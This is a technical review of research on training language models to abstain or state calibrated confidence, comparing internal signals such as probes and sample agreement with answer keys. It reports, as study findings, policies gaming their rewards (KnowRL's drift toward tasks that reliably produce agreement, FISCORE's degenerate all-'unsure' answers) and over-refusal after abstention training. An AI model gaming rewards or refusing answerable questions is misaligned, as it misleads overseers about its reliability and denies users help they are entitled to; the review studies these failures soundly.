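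Gemma's internal signals contain information beyond what it can state. In one test, the original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the team compared two ways of choosing among those that took the most common action. When the team chose by the reward probes' scores, 34% of the correctly flagged claims were fixed or properly retracted. When it chose by Gemma's own ratings of the responses on a scale from 1 to 10, 22% were, compared with 17% for a single response. In an earlier version of the project, the team used Gemma's own ratings as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more after training than before. Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not use the information it encodes. The model may be unsure whether the task calls for facts or invention, its post-training may have rewarded confident falsehoods, or its mechanism for checking facts may be poorly connected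 to its output.

Retraction is related to abstention, but an abstaining model declines to make a claim, while this policy makes the claim and retracts it after a probe flags it. The false statement therefore stays in the text. The policy also doesn't directly learn when to object, because the probes determine that. To turn this into abstention training, a developer would have to reward the policy for expressing doubt unprompted when it first reaches a fact it doesn't know. Goodfire presents the work as its first concrete demonstration of using tools like these probes to guide training.

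### Rewarding reasoning that is easy to judge

A hidden-state estimate can also shape how a model reasons towards a single answer. *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with IPoET (iterative policy-estimator training). The estimator is a second full copy of the language model that reads the question, the policy's reasoning and the answer. A linear layer converts its hidden state at the last token into a score *s* between 0 and 1. Training updates all of the estimator's weights, using answers marked against a key, so the estimator is more like the network that Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned to predict P(IK) than like a probe on an unchanged model.

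Training alternates between the two networks. The team first trains the policy with ordinary rewards for right answers and fits the estimator to the results. They then freeze the estimator and train the policy with GRPO, using a small reward for correct formatting plus

*R* = *z* − (*s* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After that, they freeze the policy, mark a fresh batch of its answers and update the estimator. They found that two rounds were enough.

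| | Estimator's score is 0.9 | Estimator's score is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Answer is wrong | −0.81 | −0.09 |

A right answer always earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most 0, so the policy gains nothing by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. It can gain by reasoning in a way that makes right and wrong answers easier for the estimator to distinguish. If the policy writes with the same confidence whether or not its argument is sound, the estimator has little evidence for telling them apart. Showing gaps and doubts in the text lowers the estimator's scores for wrong answers, which reduces the penalty.

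For comparison, the researchers trained policies with RLCR, a method that uses the same formula but replaces *s* with a confidence that the model states in words. They also tried an estimator without any feedback to the policy. These are the AUROC values, first on the kind of question used in training and then on unfamiliar datasets:

| Model and training questions | Stated confidence (RLCR) | Estimator without feedback | IPoET |
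|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA (factual questions) | 0.596 / 0.646 | 0.757 / 0.724 | 0.800 / 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.625 / 0.600 | 0.862 / 0.684 | 0.878 / 0.698 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.603 / 0.674 | 0.772 / 0.746 | 0.781 / 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.570 / 0.616 | 0.789 / 0.616 | 0.824 / 0.622 |

Most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from the estimator itself. Feedback to the policy adds between 0.009 and 0.043 on familiar questions, and the change on unfamiliar ones ranges from −0.009 to 0.014. Some of these small gains may come from the extra training that IPoET gives both networks. The team controlled for this by giving RLCR the same number of training steps, but did not do the same for the estimator without feedback. However, training the Qwen policy on HotpotQA against a frozen estimator cut the estimator's calibration error from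 0.087 to 0.055, which suggests that the policy's text became easier to judge.

Earlier papers on rewards for stated confidence found that stated confidence outperformed separate estimators. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to training the estimators for too long. When they extended training, their own estimator kept improving on its training data, but its average squared error on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.184 to 0.258.

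IPoET doesn't teach the policy to say "I don't know" or state a confidence, so a developer has to run the estimator alongside it and withhold answers with low scores. This doubles the number of weights to store. Running both models is still slightly faster than RLCR, taking 500 seconds instead of 555 for 1,000 questions, because the estimator processes each reply once, while the RLCR model has to write out its reasoning about its confidence.

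### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

GRPO already produces several answers to every question, so agreement among them costs little more than the comparison of their meanings. An and Xu build their reward on this. Their policy answers each question ten times and ends every attempt with "sure" or "unsure", and they count "unsure" as an abstention. They group the answers by meaning, using two-way entailment as in semantic entropy. If |*C*| is the size of the group an answer belongs to, its confidence reward is

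*R*c = 1 if |*C*| ≥ 5 and the model says "sure", or if |*C*| < 5 and the model says "unsure"; otherwise *R*c = 0

Take the singer's birthplace again, with seven answers of Lisbon, two of Porto and one of Madrid:

| Answer | Size of group | Reward for "sure" | Reward for "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Porto | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Madrid | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Semantic entropy assigns the question a single value of 0.80, so a trainer who uses it as a label must treat all ten attempts the same. This reward instead teaches the policy to endorse Lisbon and reject Porto as answers to the same question, which is possible because the policy writes its answer before judging it.

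This reward doesn't work without an answer key. The policy can earn the maximum reward by giving scattered answers and calling them all "unsure", or by repeating one false answer and calling it "sure". An and Xu were worried that the model would repeat false answers, so they added a reward for answers that match the key. When they removed it as a test, the model instead gave scattered answers and abstained on almost everything. The best results came from giving correctness more weight than confidence.

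The method, called FISCORE, was compared with R-Tuning, fine-tuning on semantic-entropy labels, and reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same labels. All four methods used ParaRel for training. The table gives each method's overall score for answering and abstaining, from 0 to 100, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct first in each cell and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct second.

| Test questions | R-Tuning | Semantic entropy, fine-tuning | Semantic entropy, reinforcement learning | FISCORE |
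|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (familiar) | 79.0 / 82.7 | 76.6 / 76.5 | 73.9 / 79.0 | 74.3 / 76.6 |
| TriviaQA | 49.5 / 54.4 | 47.7 / 45.4 | 65.0 / 72.0 | 70.8 / 81.1 |
| NQ | 43.5 / 38.7 | 40.0 / 47.2 | 49.5 / 55.3 | 61.3 / 66.8 |
| SciQ | 39.5 / 48.3 | 31.0 / 54.0 | 57.0 / 61.0 | 62.3 / 64.6 |

On familiar questions, R-Tuning does best with both models. On unfamiliar ones, switching from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with the same labels adds 7 to 27 points, and FISCORE adds another 4 to 12. The difference is clearest in the Llama model's over-refusal on TriviaQA, where fine-tuning on semantic entropy cut its share of right answers from 68.4% to 24.0%. The share was 47.3% with reinforcement learning and 61.7% with FISCORE.

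An and Xu credit the last step to their finer measure of agreement. However, FISCORE also rewards answers that match an answer key, and the semantic-entropy version, as they describe it, does not. That reward clearly had an effect, because the share of ParaRel questions that Llama answered correctly rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. To isolate the effect of the finer measure, they would have to give both methods the same reward for correctness. The stronger result is that reinforcement learning carried over to new questions much better than fine-tuning did, even with identical labels.

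### Rewarding agreement alone

*KnowRL* goes furthest in doing without an answer key. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, ask a model to invent tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, which gives 50 to 60 tasks per cycle. The model then judges each task *k* = 8 times, and the reward is

*r* = (number of judgements in the majority) / *k*

If six of eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.75, whether or not the model can do the task. A model that called every task infeasible would always earn 1, as would one that called every task feasible, so the reward measures the consistency of the model's judgements rather than their accuracy.

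Kale and Dhami noticed that the policy exploited this by drifting towards very easy or needlessly complicated tasks and towards wording that reliably produced agreement. They filtered out near-duplicates, badly formed text and tasks with words that give away the answer, such as "video", since a text-only model can always call those tasks infeasible. These filters block particular exploits, but the reward still favours any task on which the model always gives the same judgement.

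The paper lists a temperature of 0 for the repeated judgements. A model at that setting always chooses the most probable token, so eight judgements of one task should be almost identical and nearly every reward should be 1. Either the listed value is a mistake, or the signal contained very little information.

Both models improved on two tests after up to 30 cycles. The first measures how often a model's later judgement of a task matches what it intended when it invented the task. The second uses 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, an outside dataset.

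| Model | Consistency before | Best consistency | SelfAware F1 before | Best SelfAware F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% | 43.1% | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 48.3% | 62.2 | 68.3 |

The paper's headline gains of 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 are relative, and correspond to about 10 and 7 points for Llama. The first test is close to what the reward optimises, so improvement is expected. The SelfAware result is better evidence because the labels come from outside the model, but the scores are low. F1 combines precision and recall, and if "unanswerable" is the class to detect, a model that called all 1,000 questions unanswerable would score 66.7. After training, Llama scores below that and Qwen barely above it. The paper compares the trained models only with the untrained ones, so practice at classifying tasks might account for some of the gain.

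The method also had some outside help, since graduate-level students checked its 100 initial example tasks. And "infeasible" covers more than lack of knowledge. One task that Qwen put in this category was to find the best way of extracting social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model may decline that because it is harmful, regardless of whether it could do it. Llama's example was to identify the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction with irrefutable evidence, which no one can do. Neither task tests whether a model can tell which ordinary factual questions it would get wrong, as abstention training requires.

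## Whether internal signals teach better than answer keys

The argument for using internal signals even when an answer key is available has three steps. First, a single marked answer is a poor measure of knowledge, because when a model half-knows a fact, luck decides whether it answers correctly. Second, a model can learn to express only the distinctions that its hidden states already contain, so training it on labels based on anything else teaches it to memorise or guess. Third, internal signals predict correctness well enough to replace the answer key.

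### How far a single mark misleads

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If a trainer samples and marks one answer per question, about 300 questions will be labelled known and get an answer as their training target. The other 700 will get "I don't know", although the model knows them all equally well. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, attribute much of the over-refusal and hallucination that remain after abstention training to such lucky guesses and to correct answers marked wrong because of their format.

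However, the noise comes from marking only one answer, and a trainer can mark more answers with the same key. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes a question's expected accuracy as the share of ten sampled answers that are right, which for this question would usually be between 0.15 and 0.45. Semantic entropy also takes about ten samples, so it removes the need to find correct answers but not the need to sample. A newer estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) performs as well with 41% fewer samples on average.

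Extra samples help only if the trainer uses them well. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws 256 answers to each question and labels the question unknown only if all of them are wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time would therefore have a 92% chance of being counted as known, because a single right answer is enough.

Noise also matters less when there is more data. If a model has to predict the labels of many similar questions, each marked right 30% of the time, its squared error is lowest when it predicts 0.3 for all of them. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on over 560,000 questions to predict how far its own sampled answers agree. Agreement between two samples per question predicted correctness less well than agreement among twenty (AUROC 0.680 versus 0.736), but models trained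 on the two sets of labels performed almost equally well (0.707 versus 0.712). Marks from an answer key should average out in the same way, though probably not over the 2,000 questions that some abstention methods use.

### Labels that match what the model represents

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) state the second step most clearly in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. They expect a model's hidden states to encode semantic entropy because it is a property of the model. Correctness should be harder to extract because it also depends on outside facts and on how someone marked the answer.

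They tested this by training the same kind of linear probe on both kinds of label. For each question, the model gave one standard answer and ten more at temperature 1. They computed the semantic entropy of the ten and split the questions into a high group and a low group, choosing the cutoff that kept the values in each group as close as possible to that group's average. They trained one probe to predict the group from a single hidden state, taken at the last token of either the question or the standard answer. They trained a second probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

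Kossen and colleagues tested five models, from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B, on four sets of factual questions. They report that probes trained on entropy detected errors on unfamiliar question sets better than probes trained on correctness, although the entropy probes did not match methods that sample ten answers at test time. The two kinds of probe shared the same models, questions and type of classifier, so this is a fair test of the labels. But each entropy label summarises ten answers, and a correctness label that marks only one answer is noisier. Training a probe on the share of the ten answers that were right would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference in noise. The experiment also tested a separate detector, so it does not show that training a model on the same labels would teach it when to write "I don't know".

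Agreement among a model's answers may not capture everything the model represents, even if the model can express only what it represents. Agreement misses errors that the model repeats every time, but Tan and colleagues' probe detected many of them. The hidden states therefore contained information that agreement lacked, and extracting it required external labels.

### Agreement first, correctness afterwards

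Ni and colleagues' main experiment compares agreement labels, correctness labels and a combination of the two, using the same model, questions and measure. They took training questions from TriviaQA, NQ, ParaRel, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA; the last two require combining several facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave one standard answer and twenty sampled answers to each question. The agreement label was the share of samples with the same meaning as the standard answer. A larger Qwen model judged both agreement and correctness.

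The team attached a linear layer to the model's last hidden state and trained it, together with LoRA weights throughout the network, to predict the label from the question alone. In their combined method, EliCal, the model first learns to predict agreement on all the questions. It then trains on 1,000 questions for which reference answers are available, with the share of its twenty samples that were right as the target. These are the AUROC values for predicting whether its standard answer is correct:

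| Training labels | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | All five familiar sets | Five new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agreement measured at test time) | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Agreement, 560,000 questions | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Correctness, 1,000 questions | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then correctness on 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Correctness, 560,000 questions | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

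Training on agreement worked far better than training on 1,000 correctness labels for TriviaQA. It worked far worse for 2WikiMultihopQA, where agreement barely predicted correctness and the trained model closely reproduced that poor signal. Asking the model for its confidence, with examples in the prompt, gave an AUROC of 0.732 on those questions, so the model had better information than agreement captured. Whether internal signals predict correctness well enough therefore depends on the kind of question, and a trainer needs some labeled answers to find out.

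EliCal, which combines agreement labels with 1,000 correctness labels, worked much better than using either alone. The paper reports that it reached about 98% of the performance of training on all 560,000 correctness labels. Measured as improvement over chance, the figure is 95%, which is still very good for a method that uses only 1,000 reference answers.

Comparing EliCal with training on 1,000 correctness labels alone isn't entirely fair, because EliCal also trained on hundreds of thousands of other questions. Some of its lead could come from having enough data to fit the LoRA weights. But EliCal kept its lead when the team trained only the linear layer, which needs much less data. It also did better on MMLU's multiple-choice questions even when both methods had all 560,000 correctness labels, so learning to predict agreement seems to have taught the model something that transferred to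 an unfamiliar format. On the five new sets of ordinary factual questions, where the format was familiar, the two methods did equally well with full labels.

A larger model benefited more from a few correctness labels. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 labels gave an AUROC of 0.793 on familiar question sets, compared with 0.723 for agreement alone and 0.844 for EliCal. In all these experiments the added layer produces the confidence score, so a developer would still have to set a cutoff and replace low-confidence answers with "I don't know."

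### Discarding doubtful examples

A trainer can also use an internal signal to decide which questions to leave out of training. An and colleagues do this with a method called GeoDe. They mark the model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and fit a logistic-regression probe to its final-layer hidden states. The probe then scores the remaining training questions by their distance from its decision boundary:

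*d* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖

where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. A positive *d* means that the probe predicts a right answer, and a value close to zero means that it can hardly tell. The team keeps the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary on either side. If *d* is negative, the target becomes "I don't know"; if it is positive, the target is the correct answer.

They compared GeoDe with R-Tuning and with Probe-Tuning, which uses the probe's verdict without discarding anything. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores. One measures how well the trained model still answers the questions it used to get right, and the other how well it abstains on those it used to get wrong. The table gives the results for pre-answer probes, with Llama3-8B-Instruct first in each cell and Qwen3-8B second:

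| Method | TriviaQA (familiar) | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 74.4 / 75.0 | 58.7 / 58.7 | 63.5 / 59.3 | 25.4 / 21.0 |
| Probe-Tuning | 75.7 / 73.3 | 62.5 / 59.4 | 64.5 / 58.5 | 22.6 / 21.0 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 / 77.6 | 64.0 / 61.6 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 30.7 / 21.7 |

Probe-Tuning and R-Tuning differ only in the source of their labels, and neither is clearly better. Across sixteen comparisons, including versions with post-answer probes, Probe-Tuning scored higher in seven, lower in eight, and the same in one. GeoDe's advantage must therefore come mostly from discarding questions. Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA score fell from 77.6 to 74.6 when trained on questions at a medium distance from the boundary, and to 73.2 when trained on the nearest questions.

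An answer key can also identify doubtful questions. An and colleagues tested a version of R-Tuning that grades ten answers per question and keeps only questions with all ten right or all ten wrong. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ. GeoDe, their own method, scored 77.6 and 61.6 with a pre-answer probe, and 75.6 and 60.0 with a post-answer probe. They call the key-based filter inferior, but it beat the post-answer version of GeoDe on TriviaQA and tied it on NQ. The probe's clearer advantage is that it needs far fewer samples.

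GeoDe also needs an answer key. Its probe was trained on 10,000 marked answers, and the correct answers used as targets come from the dataset. If the probe gives a high score to a fact the model doesn't know, fine-tuning will train the model to state that fact anyway, which is the practice R-Tuning was meant to end.

Discarding doubtful questions also leaves the model with few examples of what to do when it partly knows something. This may explain a result from a test in which the model read a passage containing the answer before each question. Before abstention training, Qwen3-8B got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. Probe-Tuning, which keeps every question, reduced these to 67.3% and 13.0% with a pre-answer probe. GeoDe, which discards the doubtful ones, reduced them to 51.5% and 9.2%. GeoDe therefore gave about 4 points fewer wrong answers than Probe-Tuning, but also about 16 points fewer right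 ones.

### Stronger ways to use an answer key

R-Tuning is a weak representative of answer keys, since it marks one answer per question and fixes the target before training begins. Reinforcement learning marks every output as the policy changes, so chance successes and failures average out. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, uses this to teach a model to state its confidence. The policy reasons, answers and writes a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, which takes the place of the estimator's score in IPoET's reward:

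*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

*z* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error. If the policy states a confidence of 0.6, the reward is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 for a right answer and −0.36 for a wrong one. If its answers are right 60% of the time, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Stating a confidence of 0.9 would lower the average to 0.27, and stating certainty would lower it to 0.20.

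More generally, if an answer has probability *p* of being right and the policy states confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the policy does best by stating its true chance of success. The expected reward is then *p*², so the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For the question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the best confidence to state is 0.3, even though each answer is only marked right or wrong.

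Not every penalty for miscalibration has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the policy would learn to give wrong answers.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, some of which they removed to make the evidence incomplete. They compared RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence from a model trained only to answer correctly. "New" is the average over six other datasets:

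| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, new | Calibration error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, without RLCR | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier (a second full model) | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

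RLCR had the lowest calibration error throughout and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% without it to 62.1%. However, token probability, which needs no correctness labels, was the best signal for ranking answers on HotpotQA. It lost that lead on the new datasets, and its AUROC on mathematics was only 0.52.

The probe is a poor test of what hidden states contain because it used only the final layer, and other studies have found better signals in middle layers. Both the probe and the classifier were also trained on answers marked right or wrong, so the table compares ways of expressing confidence more than sources of labels. The order of the methods also varies across studies, since Xu, Wang and colleagues' separate estimator ranked HotpotQA answers much better than RLCR did.

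TruthRL trains abstention directly, with the same rewards as in the earlier GRPO example: 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when *p* is above 50%. Suppose the policy samples ten responses to a question, of which three are right, six are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of 1.44, the abstention 0.33 and each wrong answer −0.78. The update makes abstaining more likely without suppressing the right answers.

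Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. Their score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The averages without retrieved documents were:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B: right | Wrong | Score | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | −20.9 | 22.7 | 61.4 | −38.7 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | −13.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | −1.5 |
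| RLKF (Xu and colleagues' version) | 24.9 | 34.7 | −9.8 | 16.5 | 39.1 | −22.6 |
| Abstentions penalised like wrong answers | 36.7 | 63.3 | −26.7 | 28.6 | 70.6 | −42.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 5.7 |

With Llama, TruthRL removed about three fifths of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. Qwen's 5.7 is less impressive than the gap from −38.7 suggests, because a model that always abstained would score 0. The training also transferred well to GSM8K's maths problems, which are very different from CRAG. TruthRL got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%, while R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

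These comparisons use the same models, questions and measures, but they don't test answer keys against internal signals. R-Tuning also uses the key, with the lenient rule based on 256 samples, and Xu and colleagues' RLKF can take its labels from a key or from agreement. The comparisons do show that the timing of labels matters. When Wei and colleagues also rewarded abstention on questions they had labelled unknown before training, TruthRL's average score with retrieved documents fell from 25.6 to 23.2 for Llama. They suggest that the fixed labels no longer matched which questions the policy could answer. Internal labels computed once before training would have the same problem.

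An answer key can also be used to grade each part of an answer instead of only the whole. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) splits a model's reply into single statements or steps and has Llama3-405B check each one against a reference. For biographies, the training target keeps only the correct statements. For mathematics, medicine and code, where later steps depend on earlier ones, the target stops before the first error and adds "Unsure from here". The researchers generate several replies to each prompt and can build the target from a less accurate one, which makes the trained model more cautious.

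Training Llama3-70B this way on all four subjects raised the share of its statements that were correct from 51% to 87%. But its correct statements covered only about 25% of what a full answer would need, roughly half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. The external labels were also sometimes wrong: in a hand-checked sample, the judge mislabeled an average of 0.27 of 9.6 statements per biography and 1.14 of 7.9 lines per piece of code. HALT's baselines don't include a model trained on agreement or on a probe's predictions, so its results show what detailed external labels can achieve, but not whether they are better than internal ones.

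### Which labels to use

The results for RLCR, TruthRL and HALT can't be ranked against those for EliCal, GeoDe or semantic-entropy training, because the studies used different models, training questions and measures of success. The experiments that change little besides the labels are smaller, and their results conflict. Tjandra and colleagues' model did better when trained with semantic entropy than with R-Tuning's labels, which come from answers marked against a key (an AED of 0.364 against 0.399, where lower is better). Xi and colleagues also got better calibration by training on a probe's estimates than on the share of answers that were right. But An and colleagues found no consistent difference between training on a probe's verdicts and on marked answers, and Ni and colleagues found that training on agreement alone transferred less well than training with 1,000 correctness labels.

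When reliable answers are plentiful and resemble the questions users will ask, an answer key is a better source of training labels than the model's internal signals. A trainer should use the key to mark several of the model's answers per question, or to mark its outputs during reinforcement learning. The key is also necessary wherever the model tends to repeat the same mistakes, because using agreement among its answers as the signal would turn those mistakes into training targets.

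When there are many questions but few answers, the evidence favours combining agreement with marked answers. The trainer can first train the model on agreement, using the unmarked questions, then correct it with about 1,000 marked ones. If marking that many is impossible, agreement alone is reasonable for simple factual questions like those in TriviaQA, but a small marked sample is still worth having to check that agreement predicts correctness at all. For long replies, where checking every claim takes so much work, probes like those of Prasad and colleagues are the practical choice, provided they stay accurate as the policy changes.

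## Honesty and accuracy as different training targets

An answer key and an internal signal sometimes label the same question differently, and in those cases they train the model towards different goals. Training on the key aims for accuracy, where what the model says matches the facts, while training on the signal aims for honesty, where what the model says matches its internal state.

Let *p* be the model's internal confidence in its answer, *q* the confidence it states, and *y* the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each target then has a simple penalty:

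honesty penalty = (*q* − *p*)²

accuracy penalty = (*q* − *y*)²

We can measure a model's confidence in an answer by *p*, the share of its samples that agree with that answer. One model might say in 19 of 20 samples that Blaine Willenborg was born in New York, giving it high confidence (*p* = 0.95) in a wrong answer. Another might give the correct answer, Miami, in only 6 of 20 samples, so its confidence is low (*p* = 0.3).

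| Case | Stated confidence | Honesty penalty | Accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of a falsehood (*p* = 0.95, *y* = 0) | 95% | 0 | 0.90 |
| | 5% | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Unsure of a truth (*p* = 0.3, *y* = 1) | 30% | 0 | 0.49 |
| | 100% | 0.49 | 0 |

A model doesn't have access to *y* when it answers, so in practice accuracy training favors the *q* that scores best on average. As with RLCR's reward, that is *c*, the share of answers with a given internal confidence that are right. The honesty penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*, the internal confidence itself. The two targets therefore call for the same *q* only when the internal signal is well calibrated. If answers with 95% agreement are right 70% of the time, an honest model says 95% and an accurate one says 70%. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on both targets, using raw consistency in one version and consistency adjusted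 with an answer key in the other.

The honesty penalty also doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, as long as its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, so it doesn't push the model to replace New York with Miami. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such confident errors "honest mistakes" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* and accept that only more knowledge can remove them. A user who hears "I'm 95% sure it was New York" learns how confident the model is but comes away with a false belief about Willenborg. Under their definition, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but most users will take it to mean that the answer is probably true.

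The gap between the two targets depends on which signal is used as *p*. Token probabilities and agreement among samples don't use an answer key, so they can be far from the truth. A probe fitted to answers marked right or wrong already estimates *c*, so training a model to repeat the probe's output is largely training for accuracy, even though the number comes from the model's own hidden states.

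### The threshold for abstaining

A stated confidence can pass *p* on to the user, but abstention is a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a threshold *t* below which the model declines. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, turn the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues into a training reward. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is

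*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = [*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*] / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from answering. At 75% the expected score is 0, and at 60% it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

In this rule, *p* must be the actual chance that the answer is right. If a model's samples agree 90% of the time but are right only 60% of the time, a policy that compares agreement with the threshold will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average, so honesty alone is not enough for a model to abstain well.

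Wu and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They first drew the threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 for each question, put it in the prompt, and used the reward above. The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, declined too many questions even when mistakes carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at the strictest setting. They attribute these failures to noise from constantly changing thresholds.

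Using GRPO for this test may also have contributed. At *t* = 0.01 a wrong answer loses only about 0.01 points, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a lone abstention among wrong answers gets the same advantage as it would at *t* = 0.75.

Their working version takes the threshold out of training. The model states a confidence *q* with every answer, and a developer withholds answers for which *q* is below the chosen *t*. To get a reward that suits every threshold at once, they rescale the three payments to 1 for a right answer, 2*t* − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which leaves the decision rule unchanged. The policy answers at thresholds below *q* and abstains above it, so the average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

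*q*(2*y* − 1) + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*qy* − *q*² = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The RLCR reward trains a model to state its chance of success, which prepares it for any confidence threshold that a developer later sets for answering.

They also tried using the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward, as the source of confidence. These are the results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions unlike anything in the training data:

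| Model | BeyondAIME: right | AUROC | Calibration error | SimpleQA: right | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 (not retrained) | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

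On mathematics, the small model ranked its answers better than GPT-5 did. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers reached 36.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.786, so the confidence reward improved the ranking without lowering accuracy. At nearly every threshold, the remaining answers were correct at least as often as the threshold required.

The small model was very poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, with an error of 0.459. Wu and colleagues describe this as on a par with frontier models, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's error of 0.451 is also very poor. With a confidence cutoff of 0.5, the small model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54.0% of questions. Since it could answer only 5.8% correctly, always abstaining would have been the right choice on about 94%. At least 40% of its responses must have been wrong answers with a stated confidence of 50% or more. A fixed cutoff depends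 on the level of the model's confidence, which did not transfer from mathematics to facts, although its ranking of answers did.

The method also extends to the individual steps of a solution, using only the final answer as feedback. Multiplying the steps' confidences can hide overconfidence, because ten steps at 80% each give a plausible-looking 11% for the whole solution. Using the lowest step's confidence instead forces the model to assign low confidence to a particular step, and it raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.617 in the original model to 0.788.

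### Choosing the threshold is a judgement about costs

Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the user and a wrong one costs *c*. Answering is worthwhile when *pb* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, so

*t* = *c* / (*b* + *c*)

A threshold of 0.75 means that a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the harm and the good are equal, as in TruthRL's rewards, the threshold is 0.5. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.95. Abstaining can also do harm, since the user has to look elsewhere. If *b* is the good done by a right answer, *c* the harm done by a mistake and *a* the harm done by abstaining, the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and *a* = 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

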